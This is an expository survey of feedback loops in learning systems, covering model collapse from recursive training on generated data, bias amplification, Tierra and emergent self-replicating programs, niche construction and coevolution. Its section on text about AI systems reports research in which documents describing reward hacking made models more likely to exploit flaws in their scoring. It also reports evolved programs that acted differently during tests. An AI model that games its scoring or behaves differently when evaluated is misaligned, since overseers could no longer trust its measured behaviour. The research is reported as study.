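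They also found collapse in two simpler types of generative model. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, explains that their account separates an early stage, when rare cases disappear, from a late one, when the outputs no longer resemble the original data. It also lists three sources of error. Finite samples miss rare cases, as in the bell-curve example. A model may be too simple to represent the data, as when a single bell curve has to fit data with two peaks. The training procedure may also have its own biases. More data reduces the first error but not necessarily the other two.

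Sina Alemohammad and colleagues studied this loop in image generators in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023), whose title compares it to mad cow disease. In one experiment, they trained each new face generator only on faces generated by the previous one, and a cross-hatched pattern in the images became stronger over nine generations. Keeping a fixed set of real images in the training data slowed the decline, while adding enough new real images in every generation prevented it. Favouring higher-quality outputs, as people do when they choose which pictures to post, preserved quality but made the images lose variety faster.

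### Adding generated data instead of replacing real data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that the worst results depend on discarding old data. Linear regression shows the difference between discarding it and keeping it. The first model estimates d weights from T questions paired with noisy answers. In each later round, the previous model answers T questions, and the next model trains on those questions and answers, with noise of variance σ² added to the answers.

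If each new batch replaces the old one, every model inherits all earlier errors and adds an independent one. Ott gives the expected test error after i generations as

$$E_i = i\,\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}$$

If the learner keeps every batch, the newest makes up only 1/i of the data, so its noise moves the weights about 1/i as far. The added squared error is then roughly 1/i² of the first. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, which gives

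$$E_i \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}$$

For example, with 10 weights and 111 examples per generation, the expected errors, in units of σ², are:

| Generation | Replacing old data | Keeping all data (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.163 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.164 |

The proof by Gerstgrasser and colleagues uses the same questions in every round, but Ott shows that the error also stays bounded when the questions are new each time. Accumulation has a similar effect on the bell curve. With 100 samples per generation and the unbiased estimate, the expected variance settles at 98.4% of its initial value, according to a formula that Qiao and colleagues quote.

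Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Test performance got worse over the generations when new stories replaced the old ones, but not when the researchers kept both. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment measures drift from a fixed set of model-written text, not from human writing.

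Old pages and books remain available when developers train a new model, and new web crawls often pick them up again, so web data accumulate more than they are replaced. Replacement is closer to what happens when a model is repeatedly fine-tuned on its own latest output. But keeping everything has a practical limit, because the training set grows with each generation and becomes more expensive to train on. A compromise is to train each model on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data. Qiao and colleagues note that this has reduced collapse in experiments, although the original human data make up less and less of the sample.

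### How much real data is enough

The web also keeps gaining new human writing, mixed with generated text that usually has no label. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyse this situation for normal distributions. Their learner keeps all its data and never knows which samples are real. Let r_t be the real share of the batch added in round t, and w_t the batch's share of all the data collected so far. The estimates converge to the true distribution if and only if

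$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t\,w_t = \infty$$

If the batches are all the same size, w_t is roughly 1/t. A constant real share of 1% is then enough, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit even when divided by 100. The real share can even approach zero if it falls slowly enough to meet the condition, as 1/ln t does but 1/√t doesn't.

However, convergence can be extremely slow. When generated samples make up less than half of each batch, the mean squared error of the estimated mean is higher than with real data alone but falls at the same rate, in inverse proportion to the amount of data. When generated samples make up more than half, the error falls more slowly. Halving it takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is generated, and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99%. In a simulation that started with 20 real samples and added 10 per round, the error at 90% rose by a quarter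 before falling. With no new real data, it rose by 74% and stayed there.

Identifying generated samples is most valuable when they are common but real data are still arriving. With a million samples and 90 to 95% of each batch generated, removing every generated sample would multiply the number of real samples the data are equivalent to by about a thousand. Turgeman and Tirer note that reliable detection is still an unsolved problem.

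They also trained image generators on mixtures of real and generated photographs. Every mixture that included new real images led to better image quality than the first model's, but when the share of generated images was high, quality eventually stopped improving, which their theory does not predict. They suggest that the model or the training method was too simple. A normal distribution can fit normally distributed data perfectly, whereas an image generator may have errors that more data cannot remove.

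In *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The detector classified about half of the articles published since late 2024 as mainly AI-generated, and that share had stopped rising. This estimate depends on the detector's accuracy, and the share may differ in the text that developers select for training.

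Developers also generate training text on purpose. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) lists 40% of the model's training mixture as synthetic text and another 15% as rewritten web pages. Phi-4's good test results show that a large share of generated text does not necessarily ruin a model. But this text was planned and filtered, and much of it came from stronger models, so the results do not show that uncontrolled recycling is safe.

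Other research seems to point the opposite way. Ott describes work by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Their synthetic data have a fixed flaw, so a constant share of them produces an error that never goes away, whereas the generated data in Turgeman and Tirer's loop improve along with the model. The two results also use different definitions of collapse, of which researchers have counted at least eight. Xie and Hu's description of collapse as generally irreversible is too broad, because a model that has stopped improving is not necessarily getting worse.

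### How long old errors last

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, calculate how quickly fresh data remove old errors. Diffusion models generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. In each generation, a fraction r of the training data is fresh and the rest comes from the current model, with no older data kept. If p is the true probability density, p̂ the model's and q the density of the mixture, then

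$$\frac{q}{p}-1=(1-r)\left(\frac{\hat p}{p}-1\right)$$

The mixing step multiplies each relative error by 1 − r. Khelifa and colleagues measure the average squared error, so the contribution of an error from m generations ago is multiplied by (1 − r)²ᵐ. After ten generations, about 12% of that contribution remains if a tenth of the data is fresh, and less than a millionth if half is.

Each generation also adds new errors. Khelifa and colleagues prove that if these errors stay above some minimum size, the model continues to differ from the true distribution by at least a certain amount. They ran the loop for 20 generations on data grouped into five clusters. The clusters stayed intact with 90% fresh data, spread somewhat with 50%, and progressively dispersed with 10%. Collapse can therefore make a distribution wider instead of narrower. The theory applies only when each generation's errors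 are small, which may require exponentially more training examples as the number of dimensions grows.

### Selecting the best outputs

Developers often filter generated data before training on it, for example by keeping the samples that most resemble real ones. This works well if the real samples are representative. Qiao and colleagues examined what happens when they aren't, for instance when a hospital can compare generated records only with those of its own patients.

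Their proof concerns a learner that keeps all its data but accepts only new samples close to a fixed target. Without selection, each new batch is about as varied as the existing pool. With selection it is narrower, and in generation t it makes up roughly 1/t of the pool. The pool's variance v therefore shrinks approximately according to

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=-\psi\,\frac{v}{t}$$

where ψ measures the strength of the selection. The solution is proportional to t^−ψ. If ψ is 0.5, for example, the variance halves every time the number of generations quadruples, and it eventually reaches zero. Keeping old data slows this kind of collapse but does not stop it.

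Qiao and colleagues then divided a collection of small photographs unevenly among ten parties. In each round, an image generator produced four candidates for every one kept. After ten rounds, keeping the candidates closest to the centre of the parties' photographs gave worse results than random selection. The standard measure of distance between generated and real images, where lower is better, was 116, compared with 106 for random selection. A measure of how much of the real variety the generator covered was 0.35, compared with 0.48. The same method beat random selection on faces, which vary less, and it also helped on the ordinary photographs when each party had a representative sample.

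Letting all ten parties contribute to the scores, without exchanging their photographs, reduced the distance to 71 and raised the coverage to 0.58. This remedy depends on the parties having different gaps in their data, since it cannot restore cases missing from all of them.

### When outputs exaggerate a bias

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) studies models that label training data for later models. Suppose a set of photographs shows female healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A classifier that always chooses the most likely label will label them all nurses. If it labels an equal number of new photographs, 83% of the combined set will be labeled nurses. A classifier that chooses "nurse" at random two thirds of the time will make more mistakes on individual photographs, but the proportion will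 stay at 67%.

Taori and Hashimoto call a learning method *uniformly faithful* if its outputs have nearly the same bias as its training data, whatever those data are. Let δ be the largest difference between the two. In each round, people label m new examples and the model labels k. If the faithfulness error does not grow as the dataset does, the model's bias can never differ from that of the human labels by more than

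$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

A fraction g = k/(m + k) of the new labels comes from the model, so an error of δ returns as gδ, then g²δ, and so on. These terms form a geometric series with sum δ/(1 − g). If the model supplies 80% of the labels, the total error approaches 5δ.

In one test, half the images showed dogs and the model labelled 80% of each new batch. After 90 rounds, the share of images it classified as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, and its overall accuracy had improved because it had more data. The classifier always chose its highest-scoring label, but networks that fit their training data almost perfectly can still behave as if they were sampling labels. If a third of similar-looking training images have a particular label, about a third of similar new images tend to get it too.

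A second test involved activities, such as cooking, that the dataset associated with women. Women were the subjects in 70% of the pictures, but the first model predicted a woman in 90%. After 16 rounds, the model predicted a woman in 97% when it supplied 80% of the new labels, and in 95% when it supplied half. The initial error was so large that more human labels made little difference. For activities associated with men, the predictions moved towards men.

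Taori and Hashimoto also had GPT-2, an early language model, complete sentences using two methods. With random sampling from the more likely words, repetition stayed nearly constant, with the average number of quotation marks per output rising from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence of words, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7. Training the model until it nearly memorised its examples reduced the final average for beam search to 0.8, but also made the text less coherent and more likely to copy the training data. Sampling prevents this kind of amplification with fewer drawbacks, though it cannot correct a bias already in the human data.

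### Text about AI systems

A model can also influence its successors through what people write about it, even if their training data contains no model-generated text. If a chatbot lies to a user, news stories and research papers may describe the incident, and later models may learn from these descriptions that chatbots lie.

In one small example, early versions of Claude Opus 4 sometimes brought up details from fictional scenarios that researchers had used to study deception in an earlier Claude model (Anthropic, *Claude 4 System Card*, 2025). Anthropic attributed this to published transcripts of the study that had ended up in the training data.

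Controlled experiments provide stronger evidence that such text can affect behaviour. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Nathan Hu and colleagues trained models on invented documents about whether Claude exploits flaws in its scoring. None of the documents demonstrated this behaviour, but those that described it as common made the models more likely to do it or to show related behaviour, such as flattery. Further training of the kind developers use before release removed the most severe effects.

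Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the effect in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding documents about badly behaved AI systems made the models choose harmful actions more often in test scenarios, while adding documents about well-behaved ones reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these differences but did not eliminate them.

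These experiments measure only half of the loop, the effect of text on models. The researchers wrote the documents and chose how many to include, so the results do not show how strongly ordinary news and fiction affect a commercial model. The idea that public worry about AI makes each generation of models behave worse, and so creates more worry, is still a conjecture. Nobody has measured the gain of the full loop, and it could be negative if reports of bad behaviour lead developers to train that behaviour out.

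Filtering out text about AI would weaken this channel, but some traits can pass through data that never mention them. Xie and Hu describe experiments on *subliminal learning*, in which a model that preferred owls generated data unrelated to owls. A second model trained on these data also came to prefer owls, even after the researchers had filtered the data. The effect did not appear when the two models came from different base models, so it mainly matters when developers train a model on the output of a closely related model.

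## Evolving programs that alter the world they live in

Programs that share a computer's memory can change one another directly, because one program may run what another has written. A language model's output, by contrast, reaches later models only if someone collects it and trains on it. The learner here is a population of programs, and the environment is the memory they occupy, including the other programs in it.

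### Code that is also data

A computer stores a program as a row of numbers, and the processor carries out each number as an instruction when it reaches it. The same memory holds data, and nothing about a number shows whether it is code. Suppose 17 means "add one" on some machine. A program can copy 17 into an empty cell as data, and the processor will add one if it later reaches that cell. A running program can therefore rewrite its own later instructions or those of neighbouring programs.

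In Core War, a programming game from 1984, players write programs that take turns running in one shared memory, which they can overwrite. A player wins when the opponent's program crashes. More recently, language models have evolved the programs. The simplest program, the Imp, is a single instruction that copies itself into the next cell. The processor then moves to that cell, runs the copy, and continues around the memory. If the Imp overwrites part of an opponent, the opponent's processor may reach the copied instruction and start running a second Imp.

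Core War programs can copy themselves, but the biologist Thomas Ray thought they were unlikely ever to evolve. Ray (1991) points out in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that the game's language has only about ten operations, but about 100 billion possible instructions when addresses are counted as part of each instruction. Random changes to ordinary machine code almost always break it. Core War programs also destroy one another on contact, so nothing complicated lasts long.

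### Tierra

Ray designed a simulated computer, Tierra, to avoid these problems. Its language has 32 instructions of five bits each, so flipping any bit gives another valid instruction. Jumps refer to patterns instead of numbered addresses, so code still works after it has moved. For example, a jump with the pattern 0001 sends the processor to the nearest 1110. Only the program that owns a block of memory can write to it, but any program can read or run the code there.

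The memory holds 60,000 instructions, and each program gets a small share of processor time in turn. When the memory is about 80% full, a routine Ray named the reaper starts removing programs, mainly the oldest and those that cause the most errors. Copying errors flip about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

Ray started each run with one program he had written by hand, an 80-instruction "ancestor" that only copies itself. It finds its beginning and end, subtracts one position from the other to get its length, reserves a block of memory of that size, and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. After the computer has executed about 400,000 instructions, some 375 of these programs and their unfinished offspring fill the memory.

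Within the next few million instructions, shorter programs usually appeared that could not copy themselves. One of them came from a single flipped bit. The ancestor's copying routine begins with the marker 1100, and the whole program ends with the marker 1110. Flipping the third digit of the first marker makes the two identical, so when the program searches for its own end, it finds the start of its copying routine instead. It therefore calculates its length as 45 instructions and copies only those.

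The 45-instruction offspring has no copying routine. When it calls one, the search for the marker continues into the surrounding memory. If a complete program lies within a few hundred instructions, the offspring's processor runs that program's routine. The routine copies the block recorded in the processor, which is the offspring's own. Ray called these short programs parasites. They don't damage their hosts directly, but they compete with them for memory, and they are better competitors under rules that favour small programs.

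Parasites also reduce the supply of hosts they depend on. When hosts become scarce, most parasites are too far from a copying routine, so their calls fail, the errors move them up the reaper's queue, and they die. The hosts then recover. With mutation switched off, Ray saw the two populations cycle like predators and prey, a pattern produced by delayed negative feedback.

Some hosts evolved resistance. Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two copies of a 79-instruction host, and the parasite reproduced a little before dying out. The same parasite survived indefinitely between two ancestors. Populations of 79-instruction hosts often kept parasites out for long periods, but occasionally a 51-instruction parasite got in. Ray tested 15 parasites of that length. One could coexist with the resistant host, and the other 14 could not invade.

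Other hosts exploited the parasites. In one such program, the copying routine jumps to the host's own reproduction code instead of returning control to the program that called it. That code records the host's location and length in the parasite's processor, which from then on makes copies of the host. These *hyper-parasites* drove the parasites to extinction. The surviving programs were closely related, and 61-instruction programs evolved that could reproduce only next to similar ones, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control back. Programs of 27 instructions then evolved that sat between two of these neighbours and captured control as it passed.

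### Why Tierra needs no fitness function

Programs in Tierra copy themselves and compete for limited memory and processor time, so programs that leave more copies become more common. The simulator has no fitness function, which is a formula that scores each program so that the best ones can be copied. The number of copies a program leaves depends on its neighbours. The 45-instruction parasite does well among ancestors, but it dies out among resistant hosts and cannot reproduce on its own, so no single score could describe how well it reproduces.

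Ray's rules still influenced the outcome. If every program gets the same amount of processor time, short programs copy themselves faster, and parasites become common. If processor time is proportional to length, size makes no difference. In long runs under this second rule, programs of around 80 instructions dominated for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs of 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them within another one or two million executed instructions.

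Two populations died out soon after their programs grew longer still. Ray suspected the programs could no longer copy themselves accurately, because the rate of errors per instruction had stayed the same. At one error per 1,000 instructions, about 8% of an 80-instruction program's copies contain an error, while a 1,000-instruction program averages one error per copy.

Parasites also affected how many kinds of program survived. Ray started one population with hosts of 20 different lengths, and only the eight shortest remained after 30 million instructions. When he added a parasite to the same starting population and ran it for about as long, 16 kinds remained, including the parasite. This is a single comparison, so chance may explain part of the difference.

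Once parasites were present, evolution continued even with random mutation switched off. Parasites copied themselves inexactly and moved pieces of code between programs, which produced new combinations. The programs' own activity then produced variation as well as selection.

### Replicators from random bytes

Tierra cannot show how self-copying programs arise, because Ray supplied the first one. An earlier simulation called Coreworld started without a designed replicator, and two-instruction programs that copied themselves often took over. When Coreworld's designers added a more complex replicator, copying errors eventually made it extinct.

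In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) gave random programs far more opportunity to change one another. They filled a memory with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). In their main language, only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions, so a random program contains two or three on average. The instructions move two pointers along the memory, add or subtract one from a byte, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and repeat a section of code. The other bytes have no effect, except for zero, which can end a loop.

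In each round, or epoch, the simulator picks random pairs of programs. It joins each pair end to end into a 128-byte string and runs the string from the first byte for up to 8,192 steps. Then it cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the population. There are no memory protections, no scores and no instruction for reproduction. The number of programs never changes, so a program can spread only by overwriting others.

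A self-replicator S copies itself over its partner F:

$$S + F \rightarrow 2S$$

In one replicator that emerged, a short loop reads the program from left to right while writing a copy from right to left. The reversed copy still works because the program's instructions read the same in both directions, like the word "level".

While replicators are rare, each can become two in a single round, which gives a loop gain of up to 2. They typically fill half the memory in a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of programs. Growth stops when few other programs are left to overwrite. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also placed programs on a grid where they could interact only with others nearby. Replicators then spread outwards as a wave, and the takeover time was proportional to the width of the grid. The slower spread allowed different replicators to coexist and compete.

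### How to measure the transition

Replicators are hard to count, because one may occupy only part of a program, or several programs may copy one another. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues therefore measured the whole memory with a quantity they call *high-order entropy*:

$$H-\frac{K}{n}$$

H is the entropy of the individual bytes, which is high when many different byte values are about equally common. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that could generate the entire memory, and n is the number of bytes. Nobody can compute K exactly, so they used the size of the memory after compression. Three simple cases show what the difference measures:

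| Contents of memory | H | K/n | High-order entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bytes | 8 | About 8 | About 0 |
| Nothing but zeros | 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Copies of one program with 64 different bytes | 6 | About 0 | About 6 |

The measure is therefore high when the memory contains varied bytes in a repeated order, as it does after a replicator takes over. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues looked for a value of at least 1.

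The researchers also gave every byte in one run its own label, which was copied along with the byte. The number of distinct labels would normally fall from eight million to about three million as programs overwrote one another. In this run, it dropped suddenly as a few labels took over, at the same time as the entropy measure rose. The researchers used the labels to trace the first replicator to an interaction in epoch 2,354, in which bytes passed from one program to another. This replicator could not tolerate zeros. Zeros then spread through the memory, and a different family of replicators took over.

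### Mutation, luck and self-modification

Replicators might have arisen in three ways. One could be present in the random starting programs, random mutation could create one, or the programs could build one by rewriting each other. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compared these explanations in sets of 1,000 runs:

| Starting programs | Mutation | Epochs | Runs with a transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | About 16,000 | About 40% |
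| Random, paired in a fixed pattern | No | About 16,000 | About 50% |
| Random | Yes | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one hand-written replicator | Yes | 128 | 22% |

The transition does not require mutation. When the researchers switched off mutation but kept random pairing, replicators took over about as often as before. Higher mutation rates did make them appear sooner.

The short runs make it unlikely that replicators were usually there from the start. An initial replicator can be overwritten before it spreads, which is why the hand-written one took over in only 22% of runs. If random replicators take over equally often, a 0.3% takeover rate implies that about 1.4% of starting populations contain one (0.3/22). That is much too rare to explain a 40% success rate in the longer runs, so most replicators must have come from programs rewriting one another.

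The result depends heavily on the language. In a version of Forth, a language that keeps its working values in a stack, a single byte can copy itself into the neighbouring program, and nearly every run had a transition within 1,000 epochs. Replicators also appeared in programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor from the 1970s.

No replicators appeared in SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. They designed a variant of the language in which 25 bytes were enough, but random programs in it did not produce a replicator either, even after billions of executions. When they added a replicator by hand, it often took over quickly, so the obstacle was getting a first one to form.

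Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suspect that the length of the shortest replicator matters but is probably not the only factor. The SUBLEQ programs also barely changed the mixture of bytes in memory, so they had no obvious way to build a replicator in stages. Nobody has a theory that predicts which languages will produce replicators.

### Replication and problem solving together

In July 2026, several of the same researchers added a task. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each. They divided the programs among 32 grids, or niches, and gave each niche a polynomial to calculate, such as 2n or n² + n. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so the harder polynomials require loops of repeated addition.

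Before two programs interact, the simulator tests the first one on three random inputs. If it fails, the interaction goes ahead with probability 0.3. If it passes after an average of k steps, the probability is

$$1-0.3\,\frac{k}{512}$$

A program that solves its problem in 100 steps therefore interacts 94% of the time, about three times as often as one that fails. As before, the simulator joins the two interacting programs, runs them and separates them.

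This bias helps problem solvers spread only if they copy themselves, because the simulator never copies a program. A program that gives correct answers without copying itself gets more chances to run next to a neighbour but leaves no offspring there. Replication still has to arise from the code, as it did in control runs without tasks. But people chose the polynomials and rewarded correct answers, so these runs do not show that problem solving emerges without selection for it.

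Over a million epochs, programs evolved that could both copy themselves and solve problems. The earliest successful replicators were long chains of instructions that copied two bytes at a time and filled all 32 bytes. As they spread, the number of solved problems fell, because they had no room for calculations and overwrote programs that could calculate. Later replicators used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. They needed only a few bytes for copying, so the rest of the program could evolve to solve problems.

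LDIR replicators also took over in runs without tasks, but more slowly. They are more robust to mutation, which gives them an advantage with or without tasks. Every program in the runs without tasks could interact with probability 1, so fewer interactions cannot explain the slower takeover. When Cicala and colleagues disabled LDIR and two related instructions, programs evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time. This loop consistently replaced the long chains in runs with tasks, but in runs without tasks the replacement was still incomplete after ten million epochs.

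Some programs behaved differently during tests than during interactions. The simulator puts the input in a register, a small store inside the processor, and sets that register to zero during interactions. A few lineages evolved code that checked the register and skipped the copying steps during most tests, which saved time and so raised their chance of interacting. This behaviour was uncommon but became more frequent when slow programs were penalised more heavily.

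The niches also helped the programs find solutions. With no exchange between niches, the programs solved only linear polynomials. They did best when 5% of pairings could cross niches, which let code from an easier problem spread to a harder one. At 50%, they solved fewer of the harder problems. In another control, Cicala and colleagues devoted the whole population to one polynomial at a time. Across these separate runs, the programs solved at most 15 of the 32 polynomials, even when nearly correct answers earned partial credit.

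Programs also solved problems less often when they had to evolve their own copying code. When the simulator copied programs perfectly, all 32 bytes were available for calculation, and programs solved each quadratic problem in more than 96% of runs on average, compared with 50 to 60% when replication had to evolve. For cubic problems, the success rates were 21 to 31% with perfect copying and 4 to 7% with evolved replication. However, evolved replication led to more varied routes to the same solution.

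### Environments that outlast their makers

When a replicator overwrites its neighbour, it reproduces and changes the environment at once. Other changes are separate from reproduction and can persist after the program that made them is gone. For example, when Tierra's reaper removes a program, the code stays in memory until something overwrites it. Biologists call the equivalent in nature *ecological inheritance*. *Cultural Niche construction and human evolution* (Feldman, 2019) describes it as a change in an organism's relationship with its environment that results from its ancestors' niche construction. These ancestors can be genetic or ecological, and the previous occupants of a burrow are an example of the latter.

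In *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction*, Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman modelled this with two genes. One affects how much of a resource its carriers leave in the environment, and the amount of the resource affects which version of the other gene is more successful. The model produces *evolutionary momentum*, in which a trait continues to evolve in the same direction after selection has stopped or reversed. It also produces *inertia*, in which a trait at first does not respond to new selection.

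A simplified version shows how both can happen. Let R be the level of the resource, and p the share of the population that adds to it. Each generation keeps 90% of the old resource:

$$R_{t+1}=0.9\,R_t+0.1\,p_t$$

Suppose that a second trait, such as the ability to digest the resource, spreads whenever R is above 0.5. If everyone has been adding to the resource for a long time, R is 1. Selection then starts to disfavour the builders, and for simplicity they all disappear at once. R falls to 0.9, then 0.81, and stays above 0.5 for six generations. The digestive trait keeps spreading for those six generations, although the behaviour that made it useful has gone. If the population instead starts with no resource and everyone begins to build at once, R takes seven generations to pass 0.5, and the trait does not spread until then.

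The length of the delay depends on how quickly the resource disappears. If 99% of it survives each generation, the first delay lasts 68 generations instead of six. *Niche construction in quantitative traits* uses a similar fading resource for traits that vary by degree, such as height, and gives less weight to contributions from earlier generations. In *Evolutionary consequences of niche construction and their implications for ecology* (1999), Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman also let the resource renew and run down independently of the organisms.

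In their original model, a version of a gene that would otherwise be harmful can also spread to the entire population, because niche construction changes the conditions that determine its effect. Measuring how often this happens requires data from real populations.

### One niche or many

An inherited environment can also destroy the population that made it. In *Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments*, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) simulated individuals that live in one or more niches. Each niche's condition is a single number. Niches with higher values can support more individuals, but each individual does best at its own preferred value. Four genes set an individual's preferred value, the range of values it can tolerate, its mutation rate, and how much it raises or lowers a niche's value when it reproduces there. Half of the accumulated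 change in a niche's value disappears each generation.

They ran ten simulations with each number of niches, keeping the basic capacity of the whole environment about the same:

| Number of niches | Populations that died out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 |
| 20 | 4 of 10 |
| 50 | 3 of 10 |
| 100 | 2 of 10 |

According to the paper's discussion, populations die out only when there is a single niche, but these counts show that having several niches made extinction less likely without preventing it. With ten runs for each number of niches, the difference between one niche and 20 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences among 20, 50 and 100 could be.

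In a single niche, all members' changes accumulate in the same place. The population adapts to the new conditions, changes them again, and goes through larger booms and busts until it can't keep up. Half of the single-niche populations died out after raising the condition of their niche and half after lowering it, so even improving capacity could be fatal.

With several niches, a population can leave one that it has damaged. After seven generations without further changes, less than 1% of the damage remains, and the niche is habitable again. In one run with 100 niches, the population repeatedly made a group of niches uninhabitable, moved to the niches on either side, and later came back. It survived many of these cycles, but it had evolved a low mutation rate and died out when conditions changed in the other direction.

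The extra niches also differed slightly in their original conditions, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of having other niches to move to from that of more varied conditions. In other models, niche construction can prevent extinction. *Evolutionary models of niche construction*, an annotated list, describes one by Kylafis and Loreau in which plants survive on infertile soil only because they change it.

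### A sham-controlled test

None of these comparisons shows whether feedback from a changed environment makes evolving programs more complex. Sharma (2026) tested this in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, using a system called Genesis. Its 512 agents live on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where two chemicals react and spread. Each agent's genome determines whether it moves, secretes or stays idle. There is no fitness function, but a genome that takes too much energy to maintain cannot survive. In an earlier experiment, the variety of the agents' behaviour had reached a limit, and Sharma wanted to know whether niche construction would raise it.

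Sharma let agents use 0.05 units of energy to secrete an additional chemical. She compared them with agents in a *sham* condition, which works like a placebo in a medical trial. The sham agents ran the same secretion code and used the same amount of energy, but the program did not add the chemical to the environment. If the control agents had been unable to secrete at all, they would also have saved the energy, so any difference between the groups could have come from either the chemical or the energy used.

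In terms of the two update rules for a feedback loop, the sham removes the learner's effect on this part of the environment:

$$E_{t+1}=G(E_t,L_t)\quad\text{becomes}\quad E_{t+1}=G(E_t)$$

Everything else stays the same. If enough runs show a consistent difference between the conditions, the chemical must have caused it.

Sharma ran ten simulations of each kind for 50,000 generations. The average level of the chemical was 0.478 in the real condition and zero in the sham, so the agents did change their environment. But the complexity of their action sequences was 0.068 in both conditions, and the variety of behaviour across the population did not grow in either. Sharma concludes that niche construction was not enough to overcome the limit in a system with this kind of genome.

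The null result shows that an environment can change substantially without making its inhabitants more complex. However, it covers only one system, and the agents had just three possible actions. Their genomes were built from a fixed set of elements, which may have prevented greater complexity whatever the environment did. When complexity does not grow in either condition, a sham comparison cannot show whether the loop has no effect or another limit is blocking its effect.

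It is also unclear whether the loop was complete. Sharma lists the agents' inputs as their energy and the local levels of the two original chemicals, but not the level of the chemical they secreted. If that chemical affected neither their inputs nor their survival, the agents changed their environment, but the change could not have influenced their evolution.

In a later version of Genesis, each genome described a small network that could grow, and the system protected new kinds of network from early competition. Genome complexity and the number of species now differed between the real and sham conditions. This suggests that the original genome may have been the obstacle, but the result comes from only four random starting points and 5,000 generations. To find out whether the original system had a complete loop to test, researchers could change the level of the secreted chemical by hand and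 check whether the agents acted or survived differently.

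## Opponents and task generators that evolve with the learner

An opponent, unlike a pool of data, has its own score to improve. In *coevolution*, two or more populations evolve, and the success of each depends on the current state of the others. Each population is therefore both a learner and part of the others' environment.

Fitness has no fixed meaning in such a system. Let s(x, y) be the result when individual x meets opponent y, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The fitness of x at time t is its average result against Y_t, the opponents at that time:

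$$f_t(x)=\frac{1}{|Y_t|}\sum_{y\in Y_t}s(x,y)$$

Because the formula includes the opponents, x's fitness can change while x stays the same. Researchers study this with the "greater than" game, in which each individual is a number and the larger number wins. A player that improves from 10 to 20 starts losing if its opponent improves from 5 to 30, and a player that declines from 50 to 45 starts winning if its opponent declines from 60 to 40.

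In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) call improvement against current opponents *local progress* and improvement against all possible opponents *global progress*. Fitness measures only local progress. A steady score can mean that both sides are improving or that neither is, and a rising score may mean only that the opponents got worse.

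### Sorting networks and the lists that defeat them

A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators. Each comparator looks at two positions in a list and swaps the values if they are in the wrong order. For example, a network for three numbers might compare positions 1 and 2, then positions 2 and 3. This sorts four of the six possible orders but fails on 2, 3, 1 and on 3, 2, 1, so a random test list has a two-thirds chance of missing the fault. Suppose the lists evolve along with the network, and score when the network fails to sort them. The two lists it can't sort will replace the others, and the network's score will fall to zero until it gains a third comparator, again between positions 1 and 2.

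In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (1990), W. Daniel Hillis evolved networks to sort 16 numbers with as few comparators as possible, and also evolved the tests used to score them. His best network had 61 comparators when the tests evolved and 65 when they did not. The best design known at the time had 60. These are the best results from each method, so they don't show how much coevolution improved a typical run.

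Hillis called the networks hosts and the lists parasites. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021) explain in *Substitution of the Fittest* that his results attracted wide interest because coevolution can work even when nobody knows how to write a fitness function. Researchers soon found that coevolution can also fail in several ways.

### Cycling

Suppose player 1 always plays rock and player 2 always plays scissors. Player 2 switches to paper, player 1 to scissors, player 2 to rock, player 1 to paper, player 2 to scissors, and player 1 to rock. Each switch raises that player's score against the current opponent from 0 to 1, but after six switches both players are back where they started. Neither has become better at the game, since every choice scores 0.5 on average against an opponent who chooses at random.

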